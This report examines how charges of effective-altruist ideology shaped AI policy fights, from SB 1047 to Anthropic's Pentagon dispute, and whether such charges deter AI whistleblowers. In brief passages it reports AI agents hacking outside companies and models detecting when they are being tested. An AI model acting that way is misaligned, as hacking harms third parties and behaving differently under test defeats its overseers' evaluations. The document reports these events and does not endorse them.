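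These ties are well documented, and they were legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the fellows' salaries. The critics quoted in Politico feared that the fellows would draw Congress toward distant risks and away from immediate rules that would restrict technology companies, so they were accusing the movement of helping the industry. Lazzaro compared the fellowships with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. Paying a fellow's salary buys access, but nobody has shown that it changed a law, and by the summer of 2024 Congress had mostly given up on AI legislation until after that year's election.

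### SB 1047 and its backers

SB 1047 covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to test whether a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure. They would also have had to report safety incidents, undergo outside audits and be able to shut the model down, and they could have been liable for catastrophic harm. The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024.

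Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported both practical objections to the bill and attacks on the people behind it. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters linked to effective altruism with "EA just doing EA things." The computer scientist Andrew Ng and other opponents said that the bill's wording was too vague and that regulating models instead of their uses could make developers responsible for what customers did. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, sympathized with the bill's aim but objected that it ignored the public bodies and groups of researchers who also train models.

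The policy writer Dean Ball made the longest version of the charge in August 2024, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He argued that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had drafted SB 1047 "in all but name" after receiving nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. He thought legislators had relied on such groups because, when ChatGPT made AI policy urgent, "they were the only ones who showed up". By his account, senators in Washington then heard from more than 150 people with a range of views and became more cautious about regulation. He said this never happened in Sacramento, which he called an "ideological monoculture".

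Ball's essay makes a much better argument than most of those about OpenAI's board. He named specific grants and explained that they mattered because the group that received them had helped write the bill. He also argued that liability under the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. And he pointed to an ordinary conflict of interest, since the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services under the new law. Hendrycks later announced that he would divest.

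He was less careful elsewhere. He noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded a pro-housing campaign that Wiener championed, but a shared interest in housing is weak evidence about AI. He listed venture capitalists and large technology companies among the bill's opponents without asking what they stood to lose.

Supporters made the same kind of argument in return. Hendrycks said venture capitalists would probably have opposed the bill "irrespective of its content". In Semafor's *The brewing storm over California's AI bill*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said it was unsurprising that investors wanted to avoid regulation of their products. Like Ball, they had a point about motives, but it didn't answer Ng's or Jernite's objection.

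The two sides also argued over public opinion. The Center for AI Safety cited polls showing that most Californians backed the bill, but Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, disputed this. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accuses opponents of commissioning a poll with loaded questions. Few voters can have known the bill's details, so the wording of the questions may have determined the answers in all of these polls.

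### The veto

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) did not mention effective altruism or anyone's beliefs. The table compares opponents' complaints with his position.

| Complaint | Who made it | Newsom's position |
|---|---|---|
| The bill's backers were effective altruists | Tan, Ball | He did not raise it |
| Fear of an AI catastrophe came from an insular community | Ball | He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe |
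| The bill regulated models and not their uses | Ng and others | He largely agreed, because it ignored whether a system was in a high-risk setting |
| It would hurt small developers | Venture capitalists | He feared for innovation, but thought smaller models might prove just as dangerous |
| One state was making national policy | Ball | He thought a California-only approach might be justified |

The governor thought the bill went beyond the evidence, but he called it "well-intentioned" and did not attribute the overreach to ideology. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and on an analysis of where AI systems were heading. One of his reasons was that small models can be as dangerous as large ones. If so, a better law might have to cover more companies, which would go against the interests of the start-ups that opposed the bill.

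Governors don't have to give their real reasons in a veto message, which is a public document. Before the veto, 165 companies and organizations had opposed the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress had also opposed it. The charge of ideology may have made it easier for these opponents to reject a safety bill, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The industry's money and the practical objections would explain the veto without it.

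### How SB 53 passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how to regulate the most advanced models. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the group's report stressed whistleblower protections and consistency with leading safety practices. Wiener then wrote much of this into SB 53. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), which analyzed three state bills on advanced models before SB 53 passed, the bills focus on transparency partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

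The new law requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It left out or weakened much of what opponents had attacked:

- It does not make developers liable for catastrophic harm.
- It does not require a shutdown mechanism or, as Lawfare noted of the earlier bill, third-party audits.
- The maximum fine for an event that kills or injures 50 people, or does $1 billion in damage, fell from $10 million in the original draft to $1 million. New York's bill allowed up to $30 million for repeat offences.
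- The attorney general lost the power to write further rules. The state's technology department recommends changes to the legislature instead.

The law still uses size to decide whom it covers, which was Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall only on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. So his stated objection can't be the whole reason he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The removal of liability probably mattered more. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, written while he was deciding, gave two other reasons to sign: he had commissioned the report behind the bill, and most of his Democratic constituents did not trust AI developers to regulate themselves. It also quoted the campaigner Jim Steyer on the main reason Newsom might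 not sign, which was that he "needs money from the tech industry."

*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presented the law as good for innovation as well as safety.

Critics could have made the charge against SB 53 almost as easily, since Wiener also wrote it and it addressed the same concern about catastrophe. The bill passed once he removed the provisions that drew the strongest practical objections, which suggests that its text mattered more than the reputation of its supporters. But opponents of SB 1047 could reasonably call the outcome a success, because they got a much weaker law. Nobody can tell how much of that was due to their arguments and how much to their attacks on effective altruism.

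### Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, made a different accusation against Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had published an essay about his fear of advanced AI. Sacks wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups. *Regulatory capture* means bending regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

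Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them. He said the company preferred a single national standard to a mixture of state laws. He also listed Anthropic's points of agreement with the administration, including a $200 million contract with the Defense Department.

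SB 53's exemption for small companies is good evidence against the claim about start-ups, since a company trying to keep out small competitors would want them to bear the law's costs. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion that the law suited Anthropic, which already published a safety policy and could comply cheaply while the law forced its large rivals to publish one too. But Anthropic's record on SB 1047 doesn't look like a plan to regulate competitors out of business. In June 2024 Amodei called that kind of regulation premature, and it was only after amendments that Anthropic told Newsom the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

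In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long sympathized with effective altruism, answered the wider claim that AI companies invented the danger to make money. He showed that Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. Alexander also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad.

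Amodei expressed his fears long before he could profit from them, which is strong evidence that they were sincere. Critics of the survey could reply that AI Impacts, which ran it, has taken money from Open Philanthropy, and that worried researchers may be more likely to answer. Sincerity also doesn't rule out regulatory capture, since a company can believe in a rule that also benefits it.

Critics who accuse Anthropic of both ideology and capture have trouble accounting for sincerity. The charge of ideology is that believers will sacrifice too much for their beliefs, while the charge of capture is that a company is using fear to make money. Both could be true of different people at Anthropic, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Wilcox (2026) still combined them in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* on 24 November 2026, soon after Anthropic first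 sold shares to the public.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on use

In a 2026 dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

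Officials described these limits as the product of a belief system. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" served to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous".

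Neither limit depends on a belief that AI could end the world. Many people who have never heard of effective altruism object to mass surveillance, so attributing the limits to the movement did little to show that the limits were unreasonable. The government had a stronger argument, unrelated to the movement, that a military has reason to worry if a supplier can change the behavior of software the military depends on.

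In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld, two to one, a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

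The two courts were considering different laws, so one ruling doesn't simply cancel the other. Neither ground required a judge to decide whether Anthropic's founders were effective altruists. The California ruling suggests that if officials explain a company's position by its ideology and then punish the company, a court may conclude that they punished it for its opinions.

### The September 2026 memo

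In September 2026 the leaders of several rival laboratories called for slower AI development after AI agents hacked outside companies. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Musk and Amodei. President Trump rejected the idea and called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

Trump's officials concentrated their criticism on effective altruism. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Sacks, by then a former White House AI official, said groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

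The next week a memo circulated in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and valued "shrimp over families". Some effective altruists do work on the welfare of shrimp and other animals. The adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as builders of the movement's network, and called their connections "The Anthropic knot". The memo also brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, as well as abortion and veganism, though it did not tie Amodei directly to either of those issues.

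Anthropic had been denying ties to effective altruism for some time. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member. But effective altruism has no membership list to settle the matter, and people can share many of a movement's ideas, friends and donors without using its name. Scribner cited Time reporting that found deep ties between the movement and Anthropic's early staff and funders.

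The calls from rival leaders count against the memo's main claim, since Altman also wanted to slow down and was no admirer of effective altruism. A critic could answer that the movement paid for much of the research that made such fears respectable, and that Altman and others got their fears from that research. This is partly true, since the movement's donors began funding such work early. But the people warning of danger had also just seen AI agents break into other companies' systems.

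In October the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Thiel co-founded, took the idea further. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" by political committees, charities, research groups and advocates to win support for a government-ordered slowdown. Groups that share donors and goals often coordinate, as the industry's lobbyists do. Coordination would matter more if the groups had hidden it or misstated their evidence.

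### The reverse charge

Other critics think effective altruism is too close to AI companies to restrain them. In their account, the movement persuaded its followers that AI safety was among the most important problems, and some of them joined AI companies to work on it. A few of those companies became valuable enough to make their employees rich. Those employees now donate to the movement's organizations, including some that are supposed to evaluate the companies.

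Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicted that its share sale would bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres, who had criticized the pause letter three years earlier, regards effective altruism as a dangerous cult. The Trump adviser's memo made a similar comparison for nearly opposite reasons. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement was also too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should lead instead.

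Ball had presented Hendrycks's work on SB 1047 as a project of effective altruism. In an essay for AI Frontiers, which also published Williams's essay, Hendrycks warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Utilitarians judge actions by the total welfare they produce, and their ideas have strongly influenced effective altruism. Hendrycks may have agreed with effective altruists about the bill but disagreed with many of them about the companies. This is a reason not to infer a person's views from those of a funder.

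The charge and the reverse charge rely on many of the same facts. The Trump administration thinks Anthropic's ties to effective altruism explain why the company wants to slow AI down, while Torres and Williams think such ties explain why the movement won't stop AI. If the same grants and friendships can support opposite predictions, they are a poor guide to what anyone will do. The reverse charge has one advantage, because it concerns money that people stand to receive, and auditors can ask an evaluator to disclose gifts from the staff of a company it evaluates.

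### Which claims about money and membership hold up

| Claim | Who made it | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety | Goldman, Ball | Accurate |
| Almost all relevant parties outside the movement opposed SB 1047 | Ball | Overstated; the state senate passed it 32 to 1 |
| Fellows paid by Open Philanthropy worked for senators leading on AI | Politico, in Lazzaro | Accurate, but no known effect on a law |
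| Dario Amodei helped found effective altruism | The September memo | Misleading; he had early ties, but was not a founder |
| Effective altruism is not a theme at Anthropic | Askell | Understates the early staff's and funders' ties |
| Anthropic is basically an effective altruist organization | Torres | Overstated; it is a company with many investors and customers |

Forlini gives the usual account of the movement's origins, which begins in 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity.

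Critics have generally been more accurate about grants than about people, probably because foundations publish their grants. Even accurate totals can mislead. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* puts 2025 giving by six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism at $1.25 billion. Such donors also pay for malaria prevention and animal welfare, so that total does not measure spending on AI policy.

### Whether the charge worked

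The charge has not persuaded most Americans that the danger is imaginary. Forlini cited a recent Politico poll in which 63 percent said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini also thought that hostility to AI had grown since the administration's campaign began. But the campaign was only days old, and the heads of leading AI companies had just issued their own warnings, so the poll can't show whether the attacks on effective altruism backfired, had no effect or kept the figure from rising further.

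The charge was more useful among people who already had power, because officials who believed it could act on it without persuading the public. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic stayed in force under one law, but that dispute was about who controls military software and might have ended the same way if nobody had mentioned effective altruism. Anthropic's politics may also have mattered. One senior official told Curi and Caputo that the White House had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

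In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups favouring safety did well. This suggests, but only weakly, that the charge of ideology had not made support for AI safety a liability with voters. The same analysis found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and many voters had other reasons to reject the president's party.

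Candidates also focused mostly on other issues. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that members of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, and Capital B reported that opponents cited bills, water use and pollution. The charge that effective altruists exaggerate the risk of extinction does not address complaints about electricity bills.

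According to Transformer, the results had made strong federal AI legislation much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it, or two thirds of each house would have to vote to override his veto. An administration that has made effective altruism its opponent will therefore have considerable influence over any such law until January 2029.

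## Whether such verdicts silence later whistleblowers

When officials and investors attribute a warning to an ideological movement, they may also affect whether the next employee gives one. A *whistleblower* is a current or former member of an organization who reports wrongdoing or danger inside it. A *chilling effect* occurs when people stay silent because they saw what happened to others who spoke.

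Three risks could deter someone from speaking out. The employer may retaliate, as Morton Thiokol did when it cut Roger Boisjoly off from NASA. The whistleblower may lose money, such as unvested shares, even if nobody sets out to punish them. Opponents may also discredit the whistleblower as a movement's agent, so that people discuss the whistleblower's friends and funders instead of the warning. Someone willing to lose a job to be heard might not be willing to lose it and be ignored, so this last risk could deter even brave people.

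### What researchers have measured

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), the best-known study of the question, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. By its main count, employees exposed 17 percent, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. Among the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

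Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive a share of the money recovered. These rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards had produced more frivolous lawsuits.

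The 82 percent figure comes from at most a few dozen people describing their own treatment, and the data omit frauds that nobody exposed. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, found a better way to test whether fear of dismissal keeps people quiet. When a US state raises its unemployment benefits, workers there lose less if they are fired, but their workplaces do not become more dangerous. Workers filed more complaints about safety violations with the regulator after such increases, so the expected financial loss from retaliation does deter some people.

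Retaliation doesn't always reduce reporting, though. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association, 79 percent of US employees who had reported misconduct said in 2020 that they had suffered retaliation, up from 44 percent in 2017. The share of witnesses who reported what they saw also rose, from 69 to 86 percent. The pandemic may have affected both numbers, and more reports give employers more occasions to retaliate. Asking people whether they would report misconduct is even less useful. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), who combined 26 samples with 18,781 people in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, found that the usual predictors of whistleblowing were more closely related to people's intentions than to their actions.

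None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, isolates the fear of being discredited as a movement's agent. The closest evidence is about scientists. In 2003 some members of Congress questioned federal grants for research on sex, drug use and HIV, and a conservative group circulated a list of the researchers. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 researchers involved in the controversy and surveyed 82. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter had dropped whole topics. About a tenth said the controversy had strengthened their commitment to the work.

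Kempner's results make it plausible that political attacks change what people say. But the researchers also had reason to fear for their funding, which their critics wanted to stop, so the study can't separate the effects of reputational damage from those of financial loss. A 2021 *Nature* survey of 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about Covid-19 has a similar problem. Those attacked most often were the most likely to say the experience had affected their willingness to speak again, but many of the attacks were threats of violence, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to respond.

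A direct test would give employees at several companies the same evidence of danger and vary only whether they expected outsiders to dismiss a report as the work of a movement. Nadia Bashir's experiments on activists varied a similar label, but she measured how readers reacted rather than how willing anyone was to speak.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Before May 2024, money was probably the strongest reason for former OpenAI employees to keep quiet. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Kelsey Piper (2024) reported for Vox that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it or reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and expected to give up equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

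Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and carried Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the promise was mutual.

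The agreements predated the board's defeat, so former employees already had a contract and a lot of money to consider before speaking out. Their silence in the winter of 2023 is therefore poor evidence that the defeat or the talk of effective altruism had frightened them.

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI gave up the terms, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

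- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away money because of it;
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- to let staff discuss risks publicly while protecting trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two of the former employees. Their anonymity is consistent with fear of retaliation or career damage, but it doesn't show whether any of them also feared being called a doomer.

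### Whether dissent fell or moved into public view

Critics of AI companies' safety practices kept speaking after November 2023, and some of them had recently held senior jobs:

| Date | Public act | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Right to Warn letter | 13 people; one current employee gave his name |
| July 2024 | Complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements | Unnamed whistleblowers |
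| April 2025 | Brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit | 12 named former OpenAI employees |
| February 2026 | Public resignations | Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Public resignation | Jacob Coxon of Anthropic |

In the 2025 brief, 12 former employees opposed OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. They told the court that leaders had used that control to recruit them and to persuade them that the mission came first. Four of them, including Kokotajlo, had also signed the Right to Warn letter, so the same few people account for a good part of the record.

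Sharma led research on safeguards at Anthropic. In a letter quoted in NE Herald's *'World in peril’: Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits* (2026), he warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and also made a public statement, according to *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns*.

So public dissent did not stop. It may still have become rarer in proportion to staff, because the companies now employ many more people than in 2023. Nobody outside the companies knows how many complaints staff made internally, and anyone deterred from speaking out would not appear in the table.

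Some evidence suggests that raising concerns internally became less attractive. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati took their complaints about Altman to the board, and three of the four directors who acted on them, including Sutskever, lost their seats. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had earlier worked for FTX's charitable fund, was a researcher on OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI. He sent the board a memo about what he considered weak security. The company dismissed him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the memo was a large part of the reason. He also said that a company lawyer had asked whether he and his team were loyal, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI denied that his complaint to the board had led to his dismissal.

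If Aschenbrenner's account of the questions is right, the fight over Altman brought some later internal critics under suspicion, but this is one disputed case. There are also simpler explanations for why critics went public, since OpenAI had released many people from their promises of silence and its technology was becoming more powerful.

OpenAI's lawyers later looked for outside influence behind other critics. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that had supported SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from the company. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding groups that opposed its restructuring. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, criticized the subpoenas under his own name, despite what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career".

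### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). By the next day the post had more than 115 million views.

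Coxon's main worry was AI that improves itself without human help. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". As Stanciuc summarizes the argument, Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate under the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

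Coxon gave up equity by leaving Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been there for four months and that no equity vested before six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. This counters a common suspicion that AI companies' staff exaggerate the danger to make their product sound powerful. But he still held equity in OpenAI, which gives him a possible motive to damage Anthropic, though an unconvincing one, because he attacked both companies and wants governments to slow both down.

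Coxon had less to report than the number of views might suggest. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He did describe some things from his work, including models that detect when someone is testing them and what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China. But whereas Boisjoly had memos about a particular seal, most of Coxon's case was a judgment about where the industry was heading, and an outsider could have reached much of it from public information.

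Coxon testified that AI developers themselves "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before 2030, the one part of his testimony that outsiders could not easily have supplied. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed the claim the next day, according to Stanciuc. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.) Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at over 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

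That is strong evidence about what some of Anthropic's staff believe, because Hubinger still worked there and his employer had little to gain from the last admission. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because Hubinger had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and he and Coxon may have drawn on some of the same arguments. Hubinger also did not accept the whole accusation, since he thought Anthropic was "trying its best".

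Dario Amodei agreed with Coxon enough to join rival leaders in calling for slower development that September. But at a Stanford event on 9 November, Coxon said that the laboratories "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees don't leave en masse (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If Coxon is right about the reason, staff who threaten to leave have some influence even when nobody can protect them, as staff did at OpenAI in 2023.

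By then he was calling for political pressure on governments and an international body to check that no more than 5 percent of AI computing goes into training. He told an audience of about 200 that he found political activism "kind of cringe" but necessary. He also said he felt he was "still shouting into the wind".

### Goertzel's essay and the grant record

*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) appeared a week after Coxon resigned. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, had at first taken the story at face value, but then concluded that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the laboratories with his views already formed and timed his exit for the greatest effect. He granted that Coxon was technically very able and that his fears seemed "heartfelt".

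Goertzel based this on two ties. He wrote that Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics with technology, and that in 2022 Coxon received $20,159 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. Goertzel took the sum from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, but called the exact figure "online gossip" because he thought the records of individual recipients were no longer public.

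They are public, and Goertzel was more cautious about this than he needed to be. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, for the year from July 2022 to June 2023, lists a research scholarship of $20,159 to a Jacob Coxon under its Long-Term Future Scholarship Program. The foundation gives its own address for every individual, so the recipient can be identified only by name, but the sum and date also fit. More than 30 people received money from the same programme that year, in amounts from $1,600 to $114,050.

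The other claims are mixed:

| Goertzel's claim | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures gave Coxon $20,159 | The tax return confirms it, assuming he is the same Jacob Coxon |
| Newspeak House took money from two effective altruist funds | The return shows that Good Ventures supported both funds, but not what they gave to Newspeak House; Goertzel himself writes "reportedly" |
| Moskovitz's money supports 80,000 Hours, which advises people to take jobs at AI companies | The return lists $1.2 million for it |
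| Coxon took jobs at the laboratories in order to change them from inside | An inference from the ties above |
| Coxon's exit was part of an organized media strategy | The tax return has no bearing on it |

The last two claims matter most to Goertzel's story, and no grant record can establish them. A scholarship in 2022 shows that Coxon was interested in the long-term future before he joined a leading laboratory, but not that anybody directed him four years later. Goertzel also mentions that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the plot harder to believe, since Coxon publicly attacked a company his supposed patron had invested in.

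Pirate Wires, a news site often critical of AI safety advocates, wrote that Coxon had denied working with outside organizations, while unnamed sources said that a public relations firm, DEY., was booking his interviews. One source also said that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of stopping AI development, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) circulated the story on a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. The evidence is thin, because the sources are anonymous. If the report is true, someone facing a hundred million readers might sensibly hire help, but a false denial would be a reason to trust Coxon's other statements less.

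Coxon also behaved in ways that a loyal agent of the movement probably would not. He had told Time that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast AI 2027. But according to Grayson, Coxon said at Stanford that the people who wrote AI 2027 and people at Constellation, an AI safety research center, had privately discussed whether an Anthropic-led coup against the US government would benefit the world. This account is unconfirmed, but it embarrasses the people whose interests he was supposedly serving.

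Goertzel does well on one part of the test that separates disclosure from a smear, naming specific ties, and worse on another, showing how those ties changed what Coxon said. It was fair of him to tell readers about a grant that most news reports had left out.

### What an earlier belief shows about a witness

Coxon's earlier interest in AI risk would count heavily against the story that a programmer with no such worries suddenly became alarmed by his work. If he already expected disaster, his resignation is weaker evidence of what he found inside Anthropic, because he might have left a fairly careful company too. The same reasoning applied to the OpenAI directors' votes.

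It counts for much less against statements that others can check. Coxon's scholarship has no bearing on whether Hubinger believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction, or on whether models recognize tests, which researchers can measure. The forecast that competition will force companies to cut corners is best judged by how companies behave under competition. A listener who had been relying on Coxon's personal alarm should discount it somewhat, and then look at the rest of the argument.

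Many people joined the laboratories because they feared AI, so a witness's earlier belief can even explain how they came to have inside knowledge. Disqualifying witnesses for ties to the movement would exclude many of the people who work on safety there, but not their colleagues who have valuable shares and no such ties. Courts let lawyers ask witnesses about bias and then hear the evidence. The False Claims Act goes further and pays people to come forward, though a reward is a more obvious motive to exaggerate than a scholarship.

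An employee who speaks out can now expect someone to find an old grant within a week. Digital Journal's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes a movement facing "accusations of cult-like behavior and alarmism". Coxon spoke out even though he seems to have known how he might sound. He told readers that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly". Nobody knows how many of his colleagues decided not to speak.

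### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly deal with retaliation by an employer. Three sets of rules matter most for AI companies:

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | A proposal, introduced in Congress in May 2025 | In force; covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
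| Who is covered | Employees of advanced AI developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and directors |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law on AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security flaws that could let others steal the technology | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws |
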